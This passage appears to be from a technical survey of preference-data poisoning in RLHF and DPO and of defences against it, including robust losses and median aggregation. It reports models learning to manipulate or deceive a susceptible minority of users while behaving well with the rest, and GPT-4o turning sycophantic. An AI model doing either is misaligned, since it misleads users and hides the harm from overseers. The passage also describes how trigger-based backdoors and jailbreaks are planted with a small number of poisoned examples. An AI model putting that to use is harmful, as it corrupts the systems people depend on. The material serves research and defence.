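*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used a dataset whose annotators wrote their own prompts and chose the more harmless of two answers. The study simulated a few annotators who wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The simulated annotators labelled the harmful answer as better whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

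The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After poisoned examples replaced 0.5% of the data (212 conversations), that figure fell to about 43% for prompts with the trigger and stayed at about 74% for prompts without it. *Aligning to Illusions* found that halving the whole reward signal takes far more false labels. This attack needs fewer because no honest label involves the trigger.

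The policy was harder to corrupt than the reward model. A false reward for harmful answers has no effect until the policy happens to write one during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr trained chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward models, and the backdoor appeared in the chat models' answers only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, was false. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed only 3%.

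These thresholds assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for policy training and doesn't check the labels. They also come from 2023 models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested over twenty models and found that the effect of poisoned preference data grew with its share of the dataset, and that larger models were not inherently more resistant.

An annotator who can't write prompts has to work with the comparisons she is given. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed this case for DPO. They used simplified policies in which every answer has a list of features and the policy gives each feature a weight. Each label pushes the weights in the direction that makes the label more likely. Let p be the probability that the current policy gives to the honest label, and let τ be the penalty weight from the DPO formula:

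push from the honest label = τ(1 − p) × difference in features

push from the flipped label = τp × difference in features, in the opposite direction

Flipping a label removes the honest push and adds the false one, so the total change is τ times the difference in features, whatever the policy has learned so far. But the relative strength of the two pushes depends on what the policy has learned. If it already gives the right answer a probability of 95%, an honest label pushes with strength 0.05τ and a false one with strength 0.95τ, so it takes 19 honest labels on that comparison to offset one false label.

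Yang and colleagues use this to find a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs. Suppose an attacker wants the policy to end up with particular weights, and at those weights the clean data would push it away with total strength G. If each answer's features have length at most 1, one flip can supply a push of at most 2τ, so she needs at least G/(2τ) flips. With G = 20 and τ = 0.1, that is 100. She may fail however many labels she flips, because the existing comparisons may not combine to give the push she needs. In a full language model, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so the bound helps explain the mechanism but doesn't estimate how many flips a real system would require.

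### Suppliers who control whole examples

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied suppliers who offer developers data that contains a backdoor. Developers have a reason to use the data because it also raises their models' scores on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

With supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers, the attack worked in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned. The benchmark score rose every time, and the models showed the planted behaviour on 82% to 100% of new prompts meant to trigger it.

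Poisoning preference data had a weaker effect. The researchers used DPO to train two models on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make the models criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The rate of negative answers on new prompts rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet both models had learned the false preference. They gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative on about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, compared with less than 7% before training.

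Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains a relative preference. Suppose a planted answer has a probability of one in a million and its alternative one in ten thousand. If training doubles the planted answer's probability and divides the alternative's by a thousand, the model favours the planted answer by 20 to 1 but still almost never writes it. This could also explain why the wag experiment did better on multiple-choice questions, which test relative preference. Wu and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their fine-tuning and DPO experiments used different models and tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

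DPO did not protect image models in the same way. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the preference pairs used to train two image generators. Each attack linked a subject in the prompt to an unrequested feature in the picture. The table shows the share of pictures with that feature from one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

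| Subject and planted feature | Clean model | Poisoned, DPO | Poisoned, Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 5% | 41% | 93% |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 2% | 88% | 68% |
| CEO, baldness | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| Fruit, strawberries | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| Old person, eyeglasses | 8% | 92% | 88% |
| Cat, anime style | 0% | 16% | 2% |

The attack on cats failed, probably because the clean model drew no anime cats in 256 attempts. Policy training multiplies existing probabilities, so it has little effect on one that is close to zero. Most of the other features appeared at least occasionally before the attack. That may partly explain why DPO did more damage here than in the language experiments, although no one has tested the two under matched conditions.

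In this study, the annotators labeled honestly, but the reward model still learned the wrong preference from their labels. The supplier altered pictures so slightly that people saw nothing odd, but the image encoder inside the developer's system detected a planted feature. Annotators then compared each altered picture with a deliberately poor one. In a blind trial with 120 pairs, they preferred the altered picture in 92% and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. This version of the attack works only if the supplier knows which encoder the developer uses.

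### Does the number or the share of false examples matter?

Most of these studies report the share of poisoned data. When the size of the dataset is fixed, the share and the number of poisoned examples rise together, so we can't tell from the results which one causes the damage. A developer can dilute false feedback by collecting more honest feedback, but this helps only if the share matters. If the number matters, a large system is as exposed to a given attacker as a small one.

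Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked about equally well at every model size with 250, although the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

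Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test preference learning, but Hillel and colleagues' false-news result, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, is consistent with the same pattern under KTO.

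We think the explanation lies in what the clean data is about. Suppose a dataset has 100 false examples about wags and no honest ones. Ten thousand honest examples about cooking and grammar don't contradict them, so all the evidence about wags is still false. Adding 900 honest examples about wags would reduce the false share of that evidence to a tenth. On this view, the share matters only among examples that bear on the behaviour in question. Hillel and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that the poisoned examples all change the model in the same direction while most clean feedback changes it in unrelated directions.

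The design of the fine-tuning experiment fits this account. Souly and colleagues always included as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated data. None of the honest examples contained the trigger. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' bound, more honest comparisons raise G only if they involve features the attacker wants to change. Ten times as many such comparisons make G about ten times larger, which raises the minimum number of flips.

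Clean feedback can undo an attack when it covers the subject the attack targeted. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned an image model to draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker, then trained it with clean reinforcement learning on varied joker prompts, and the planted association faded. Unrelated clean data may help too, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text alone, the backdoors weakened at different rates depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into training.

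Some results do suggest that the overall share of false feedback matters. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of false pairs an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the original dataset. The attacker in that proof wants to impose a complete target policy, which probably conflicts with much more of the honest data than changing one behaviour would.

Rando and Tramèr also concluded that the share of false data was more important in policy training than the total number of poisoned prompts. Training twice on a dataset with 3% false data was less effective than training once on one with 5%, although it involved more poisoned prompts. But repeating an example is not the same as adding a new one. In one of Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 100 separately written poisoned examples produced the planted behaviour at least 99% of the time. When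 they made 200 by repeating or paraphrasing 50 originals, the rate stayed below 8%. The datasets differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on conclusions drawn from repetition.

The question is still open for RLHF with a separate reward model. Answering it would require an experiment that keeps the false labels fixed and adds honest ones, first on unrelated subjects and then on the same subject.

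The share of corrupted data matters for a model's general quality, as opposed to a single planted behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a controlled share ε of random corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss in quality roughly followed Cε^a, where C and a were fitted to the data and varied with model size and length of training.

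By a simple argument, the exponent a should be 2. Training on clean data brings a model close to the point where its error is lowest. A small share of bad data moves it away from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and near a minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% would then reduce the damage by a factor of 100. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, and attribute this to rare but influential examples that the simple argument leaves out. Backdoors are still very different, because a few hundred coordinated examples can plant a behaviour while making up far too little of the data to affect general quality.

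### Why averages can hide the damage

A language model's answers depend on what each person writes, so false feedback can change the answers a small group gets without changing anyone else's. Suppose a model's answers are worth 80 points to each user, and retraining on false feedback lowers this to 30 for 2% of users. The average falls by one point, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

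The average can even go up if the developer measures quality by votes. If users normally approve of 80% of answers, but the affected 2% approve of every answer because the model flatters or deceives them, overall approval rises to 80.4%.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what training on user feedback can reward but doesn't measure how many real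 people are susceptible.

The susceptible users voted for answers that pleased them, and the model learned in training which answers those were. They did not intend to distort it. A malicious group could produce the same pattern deliberately by voting only on prompts about one subject. To find either kind of damage, a developer has to know in advance which groups and subjects are at risk and test each one separately.

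### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked helpful may have caused the problem in combination.

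The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to manipulate GPT-4o. Whether its users misreported depends on what a thumbs-up was supposed to mean. The votes were probably sincere if it meant "I enjoyed this answer", but if OpenAI wanted to know which answers served people well, a vote for flattery was misleading even when the voter meant it. The episode is good evidence that user votes can help shift a deployed model in a direction its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker would have to outweigh or avoid the votes of ordinary users, which in this case seem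 to have favoured flattery already.

We know of no public case since then of someone using votes to plant a false claim in a deployed chat assistant. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see how companies screen and weight votes. Hillel and colleagues reported their attack to major providers but could test it only on open models, without whatever safeguards the commercial systems have.

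## Training methods that tolerate a share of false labels

A developer who suspects that some labels are false, but can't tell which, can change how the model learns from them. The methods below use pooled data and ignore who gave each label. Each makes an assumption about how the false labels arose and may fail when that assumption is wrong.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that labels are reversed at random, each with the same probability ε regardless of the question. It also assumes that ε is below one half and that the developer knows its value.

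For each comparison, ordinary DPO minimises a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy in training gives to the recorded label. Robust DPO (rDPO) replaces this with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × (−ln p) − ε × (−ln(1 − p))] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term is the loss under the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true labels.

If 730 of 1,000 sincere people prefer A to B, the true reward difference is 0.99. If chance then flips 20% of the labels, A keeps 584 of its votes and gains 54 from B, for a total of 638. Ordinary fitting gives a difference of ln(638/362), or 0.57. The corrected loss is smallest at p = (0.638 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.73, which restores the difference to 0.99. Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. It gives a difference of 0.33 on this pair, because it lowers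 the policy's confidence in every label and doesn't undo the flips.

The correction is sensitive to the assumed rate. Suppose the developer sets ε to 20%:

| True flip rate | Labels for A, out of 1,000 | Corrected difference (truth 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 730 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 684 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 638 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 592 | 0.63 |

If more than 80% of the labels on a pair favour the same response, no finite gap between the two responses minimises the corrected loss, so the gap grows until something else in training stops it. A pair with only one label always meets this condition, so rDPO depends on many pairs sharing the same model weights.

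Now suppose the dataset has five topics of equal size, and the false 20% consists of every label on one topic. On a pair like this one within that topic, only 270 labels favour A. Ordinary fitting infers −0.99, and the correction changes this to −2.02, about twice as far in the wrong direction. The correction has almost no effect on a smaller attack. If the topic makes up 2% of the data and the developer sets ε to 2%, the result is −1.04.

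Chowdhury and colleagues prove their guarantee for policies that are linear in d features and trained on n comparisons that cover those features well. If each label is flipped at random with probability ε, the error is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. The error approaches zero as n grows, because random flips at a known rate distort every comparison in a predictable way. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove.

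In their main experiment, GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps on these noisy labels, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 on the noisy labels, and conservative DPO reached 0.83. The researchers also applied the correction to a separate reward model, which raised the final policy's reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

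Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B models trained with rDPO to ones trained with ordinary DPO on the same labels, 20% to 30% of which were flipped. The rDPO models won 44% to 48% of the time (50% would be a tie) on one dataset and 40% to 42% on another. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that rDPO slowed the decline under random flips, but that performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers may have tuned rDPO less carefully than their own methods. Even so, the result on film reviews may not carry over to large chat models.

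### Giving each label its own error term

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that flips are random. They assume only that most labels are sound. Let g be the fitted reward difference in favour of the recorded label. Their method, R³M, gives label i an error term δᵢ of its own:

P(recorded label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + δᵢ)))

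Training fits the rewards and the error terms together, with a loss for each label of −ln P + λ|δᵢ|. The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, discourages the method from explaining away every label as an error. For given rewards, the best error term is

δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − g, 0)

The error term is zero for labels to which the reward model already assigns a high enough probability. For other labels, substituting the term's value back into the loss shows that the label pushes on the reward difference with a strength of exactly λ. Without an error term, the strength would be 1 − p, so R³M in effect caps the push at λ. In the earlier example, where a false label pushed 19 times as hard as an honest one, setting λ to 0.5 reduces the ratio to 10.

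The theoretical guarantee covers n labels of which s are false, in any pattern. The squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times (s + m)/n, where m is the number of prompt-answer combinations. This bound grows linearly with the false share s/n, so more data is guaranteed to remove the error only if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The proof also assumes a limit on how far the probability of each false label can be from its honest value, which excludes a person who reverses her answers with certainty.

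We think the theorem has little bearing on R³M itself, because the theorem's penalty corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value ln(1/λ − 1) is minus infinity, so every error term is zero and the method reduces to ordinary fitting with a limit on the size of the rewards. The bound therefore doesn't show that error terms help, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on labels generated from a known reward. In their harshest test, they flipped the labels on the clearest pairs, those with the largest difference in true reward. The table gives each robot's return as a fraction of the return of a robot trained on the true reward.

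| Robot and method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah, R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant, ordinary | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant, R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper, ordinary | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper, R³M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, though often by less than the variation between runs. With a quarter of the labels flipped, neither method learned much.

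They also applied R³M to DPO with Llama-2 7B on two human-labelled datasets, without adding any false labels. Claude 3 judged the answers against those of the starting model. The win rate rose from 60% with ordinary DPO to 64% with R³M on dialogue, and from 58% to 62% on summaries. R³M gave an error term to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3 disagreed with these labels more often than with the others, which suggests that some were mistakes, though it could also mean that some annotators had unusual tastes.

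### Robust estimation and pessimism

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow the strongest attacker. She inspects the whole dataset and then rewrites any share ε of it, including the answers as well as the labels. Their approach has three steps:

1. Fit the reward weights θ by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that fit each other best. In practice, the algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that the current weights make most likely and refitting the weights to them.
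2. Where the data doesn't cover every feature, keep all the weights that explain the data nearly as well. The permitted shortfall in average log-likelihood is 6εH√d plus a term that shrinks as N grows, where H is the number of steps in the task and d the number of features.
3. Choose the policy whose advantage over a reference policy is largest under the least favourable weights in that set.

The third step is pessimistic because it avoids answers whose value is uncertain. If, given the data, answer A could be worth 0 to 2 more than the reference and answer B 0.8 to 1 more, the rule picks B. A few false labels in favour of A might raise its average estimated value, but they can't easily remove the uncertainty.

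The guarantee limits how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best one. How this limit grows with ε depends on how well the comparisons cover the features:

| What the comparisons cover | Growth of the bound | Value at ε = 1%, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | Nearly proportional to ε | About 0.01 |
| The combinations that matter for the best policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
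| The same, plus a condition on the best policy's average features | √ε | 0.10 |

More data does not shrink these bounds once the dataset is large, because the attacker's share stays the same. The constants are also large. The bound in the last row contains a factor of H²d^(3/2). For a one-step task with 100 features and 1% false data, that bound comes to 100 if we set the other constants to 1. Rewards in this model can't differ by more than 20, so a bound of 100 guarantees nothing.

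The theorem in the first row assumes that even the least-covered combination of features varies across the comparisons by at least five times ε. A backdoor trigger that appears only in the attacker's examples violates this condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee against the kind of poisoning that needs the fewest examples.

Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in preliminary simulations on a grid world with linear rewards, and they list fine-tuning a language model as future work.

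### Errors that someone has chosen

Random flips partly cancel each other, but an attacker can choose flips that all push training the same way. In the linear setting of Yang and colleagues, suppose every flip pushes by the same amount. Once rDPO has removed the average effect of 100 random flips, the remainder is typically about as large as the effect of 10 flips, while 100 flips chosen to push in one direction have the combined effect of all 100. rDPO also makes each flip shift training 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much as it would under DPO, or 1.67 times at ε = 20%.

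Deliberately false labels need not look unlikely to a model. Suppose 60 of the 100 labels on a rare topic are false. A model fitted to them learns the false view and assigns low probability to the 40 honest labels. Trimming the least likely 1% of a 10,000-label dataset could then remove all 40.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the value of ε that works best on held-out data, but this won't necessarily reveal the problem. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels from which a reward model learned most about safe behaviour. Its safety score fell substantially while its chat score barely changed, so a developer who tuned ε on chat quality would have no reason to raise it.

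Most 2026 papers on robust preference optimisation still rely on random flips, but *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also used a systematic error. The researchers flipped labels to favour shorter answers and trained Pythia-2.8B on the resulting data. Dr. DPO, a robust variant from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), did worse than ordinary DPO once 20% of the labels were flipped this way, although *CompassDPO* had found it to be the strongest existing method under random flips. GAPO, the new method in *Learning Where It Matters*, gives less weight to pairs whose preference margin is fragile, and its accuracy declined gradually. This is encouraging, but the flips followed a fixed rule, and an attacker who knew how GAPO assigns weights might target other pairs.

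Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, first identify the pairs whose labels an attacker would gain most from flipping. Their Trim-K method removes the top K of these pairs, and a softer version gives them less weight. In the linear model, a developer can rank pairs by potential damage using only their feature differences, without knowing which labels are false. Suppose 100 pairs have a feature difference of length 2 and the rest have one of length 0.5. An attacker who flips 100 labels can shift the total gradient by up to 200τ, where τ is DPO's penalty weight. Removing those 100 pairs lowers the limit to 50τ.

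Their bounds hold for every set of at most K flips, including those chosen by a deliberate attacker. But when nobody is lying, the removed pairs are the most informative ones, and the bounds include a separate term for the bias caused by removing them. The bounds also assume linear policies and training that stays within a bounded region.

### What happens to sincere minorities

Suppose 638 of 1,000 labels favour A. Perhaps 73% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels were flipped at random, or perhaps about 64% prefer A and everyone was sincere. We can't tell which is true from the labels alone. If everyone was sincere, a method that assumes random flips will treat some of the minority's sincere labels as errors.

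The next table shows the result of applying each approach to the earlier pair, where 730 people sincerely prefer A and 270 prefer B. The true difference is 0.99 throughout.

| Method | Nobody misreports | 20% random flips | Every label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitting | 0.99 | 0.57 | −0.99 |
| Flip-rate correction, ε = 20% | 2.02 | 0.99 | −2.02 |
| Error terms, λ = 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.93 | −1.48 |
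| Trimming the least likely 20% | 2.34 | 1.37 | −2.34 |

All three robust methods favour whichever side has more labels on a pair, whether or not those labels are sincere. When nobody misreports, they exaggerate the majority's lead. Trimming does this most, because it discards the labels of 200 of the 270 people who prefer B. When every label is false, the methods strengthen the false view. In a real model, pairs share weights, so the distortion would spread differently. Weaker settings harm minorities less but also give less protection against false labels.

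Robust methods can do worse than ordinary DPO on unaltered data. *PLC-DPO* reports that another robust method, ROPO, beat ordinary DPO 69% of the time when 30% of the labels in one dataset were flipped, but only 26% of the time on the unaltered version. On a second dataset, ROPO did no worse than ordinary DPO with unaltered labels. These figures measure overall answer quality, and we know of no comparison of robust losses that reports results separately for people with minority views.

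Information from outside the labels can help distinguish error from disagreement. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) tested flipping up to 40% of the labels, and the most robust variant used an external reward model that the corrupted labels had not influenced. This method works only if the developer trusts the people whose preferences trained the external model. If those people also left out the minority's views, the method will misclassify sincere disagreement as error.

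## Combining people's preferences so that no one can pull far

A designer who fits a separate model for each person, instead of pooling everyone's labels, can then combine the models with a rule that limits each person's influence. The median is the obvious choice, because one extreme report barely moves it unless opinion is split.

### The median on a line

In 1980, Hervé Moulin proved that the median is strategyproof when people choose a point on a line and have single-peaked preferences. A person's preferences are single-peaked if she has an ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose people vote on how long a chatbot's answers should be, the median is 200 words, and your ideal is 300. Raising your vote to 1,000 leaves the median at 200, because your honest vote is already above it, and lowering your vote below 200 can only make the answers shorter.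 El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that the result also covers groups, so no group can agree on a lie that benefits all its members.

The median's guarantee that no one gains by misreporting fails without single-peaked preferences. Suppose three people set a chatbot's tone on a scale from 0 (casual) to 10 (formal), and two of them vote for 0 and 5. The third person's favourite is 10, but she would rather have 0 than a mixture. An honest vote for 10 would make the median 5, so she does better by voting for 0, which makes the median 0.

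An even number of voters is also a problem, because there is no single middle value. If two people want 0 and 1 and the rule picks the midpoint, the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. Moulin fixes this by adding a fictitious voter whose report never changes. If that report is 0.5, the median is 0.5 and neither person can get a better result by lying.

### Two medians for many features

A reward function has many weights, so the designer needs a median that works on lists of numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. The geometric median is the list of weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports.

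The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can give very different results. Suppose three people divide a budget among three projects, and each wants the whole budget to go to a different project. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which funds nothing, while the geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

If each person wants the result to be as close as possible to her ideal, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can do better by lying alone. Groups can still gain by colluding. In the budget example, if the first two people both report (1/2, 1/2, 0), that becomes the result, and each of them ends up 0.71 from her ideal instead of 1.

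The geometric median gives voters a reason to lie even when they act alone. We can picture each voter pulling the result towards her report with one unit of force, and the geometric median as the point where the pulls balance. With three voters, balanced pulls point 120 degrees apart. Suppose the first voter's report is so far to the right that her pull always points right. The result then has to lie on a fixed line through the second voter's report, and the third voter can slide it along that line by changing her own report. If she reports honestly, the result falls short of the point on the line nearest her ideal. By lying, she can move it to that point, which reduces its distance to her ideal from 1 to 0.87.

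In other cases, a voter can gain much more by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if an honest voter's distance from the result is never more than 1 + α times the smallest distance she could achieve by lying. They prove that the geometric median doesn't satisfy this for any α. Their proof uses voters who disagree widely on one feature and nearly agree on the rest. Voters far out on either side keep pulling with the same force as the result moves between them, so the result moves easily along the contested feature and hardly at all in other directions. A strategic voter gains by directing more of her one unit of pull along the contested feature.

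Very large gains require her ideal to lie in a precise spot, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. They also prove a weaker guarantee for large electorates whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution with at least five dimensions. Let Λ be the result's resistance to being moved in its stiffest direction divided by its resistance in its loosest. The guaranteed α is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and at most Λ − 1. If the result moves equally easily in all directions, Λ is 1 and α is zero. α is at least 0.25 at Λ = 4 and at least 4.05 at Λ = 100, where the guarantee would allow a liar to get five times closer to her ideal. In a simulation with 500,000 reports and strategic voters holding 1% of the voting power, the gain from lying grew as the reports became more unevenly spread.

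If everyone exaggerates on the contested feature, the reports also become more polarised, which strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that rescaling the features to weaken pulls along that feature can remove this incentive, but they leave open how to compute the right scale.

Against malicious groups, the geometric median does better. No minority can drag it arbitrarily far, even by colluding. But for two features, Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that every strategyproof rule that treats voters equally and responds smoothly to their reports is a form of coordinate-wise median. A designer who is mainly worried about individual strategic liars therefore has little choice. (Solidago uses a regularised median, which also limits how far one voter can swing the result when opinion is split.)

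### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

These results assume that people report their ideal weights directly and care how close the combined weights are to their own. In RLHF, the designer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, and people care about what the trained policy does. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs, a method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, adapts the coordinate-wise median to this setting.

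Suppose three labelers judge answers that differ only in warmth. A policy can set warmth anywhere from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each labeler, find the reward weights that make her labels most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE. Say the three estimates for warmth are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.9.
2. Around each estimate, build a confidence set of the weights that her labels don't rule out. If the margin is 0.2, the sets run from 0.1 to 0.5, from −0.1 to 0.3 and from −1.1 to −0.7.
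3. Take the coordinate-wise median of every possible choice of one set of weights per labeler. Here the medians run from −0.1 to 0.3.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians. A warm policy could be worth −0.1 per unit of warmth, and a cold one could be worth −0.3 per unit of coldness.
5. Choose the policy with the best score. In this case it is the neutral one, which scores zero.

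If more labels cut the margin to 0.05, the medians run from 0.05 to 0.15, and the algorithm picks the warmest policy.

When there is no uncertainty, the method is exactly strategyproof. Only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to turn each feature up or down. Lying doesn't help, for the same reason as under the earlier voting-by-issues rules, although here people vote on features instead of queries.

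Uncertainty brings back a small incentive to exaggerate. In the example with wide margins, the second labeler's true weight is 0.1, but the algorithm can't determine from her honest labels whether it is positive. If she labels as though it were 0.5, her confidence set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, every possible median is positive, and the algorithm picks the warmest policy, which gains her 0.1. The gain is small because the lie works only when her true weight is too close to zero for her honest labels to show whether it is positive or negative.

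Exaggeration of this kind can leave the group worse off, contrary to what Kleine Buening and colleagues argue. In our example, the three weights add up to −0.5, so the warmest policy is worse for the group than the neutral one.

### How much a labeler can gain

For d features, k labelers and n comparisons per labeler, Theorem 4.1 limits labeler i's gain from lying, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

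constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Ignoring the logarithm, this is of order κ√(d/n). The constant depends on how large a labeler's reward for an answer can be. From the formula in the proof, it includes a factor of about 5 if the limit is 1, and about 150 if the limit is 5.

The coverage term κ measures how well a labeler's comparisons cover the features that policies could change. If warmth is the only feature and the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit of it, κ is 1. If only one comparison in a hundred has that difference and the rest show equally warm answers, κ rises to 10, and the labeler needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. With ten features, κ is about 3.2 even if each varies by one unit independently of the others, because a policy can change all ten at once.

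Most guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require good coverage only of the best policy, but this one requires it for every policy, because a lie could in principle lead to any of them. A weaker guarantee, that honesty is nearly optimal when everyone else is honest, requires coverage only of the policy that honest reports would produce. κ depends on the comparisons the labeler receives and not on her answers, so she can't change it, but the designer can lower it by choosing comparisons that vary every feature.

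### What the hyperrectangle assumption rules out

The theorem also relies on the earlier assumption that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. Formally, the average feature levels that policies can achieve must form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions.

The two actions from the earlier example show why this matters. Action a has features (1/2, 1/2) for brevity and warmth, and b has (3/4, 0), so a policy can't add warmth without losing brevity. Suppose three labelers have weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (0.5, 0.4), which makes a worth 0.45 and b worth 0.375, so the method picks a. The first labeler prefers b, which she values at 0.75, to a, which she values at 0.7. If she claims not to care about warmth, the median becomes (0.5, 0) and the method picks b. The designer already knows everyone's reported weights exactly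 in this example, so more data wouldn't prevent this.

Real answers often involve this sort of trade-off, since a shorter answer usually leaves something out and a more cautious one is often less useful. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the shape of the achievable set for a system that chooses between two answers to each query. By their formula, this set is a box aligned with the features only if the two answers to every query differ in a single feature. We therefore think the assumption is unlikely to hold for a chat assistant, though how much a labeler could gain from realistic violations is unknown.

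### The welfare loss and the number of comparisons

If everyone is honest, Theorem 4.2 limits the average welfare lost, relative to the best policy, to a quantity of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

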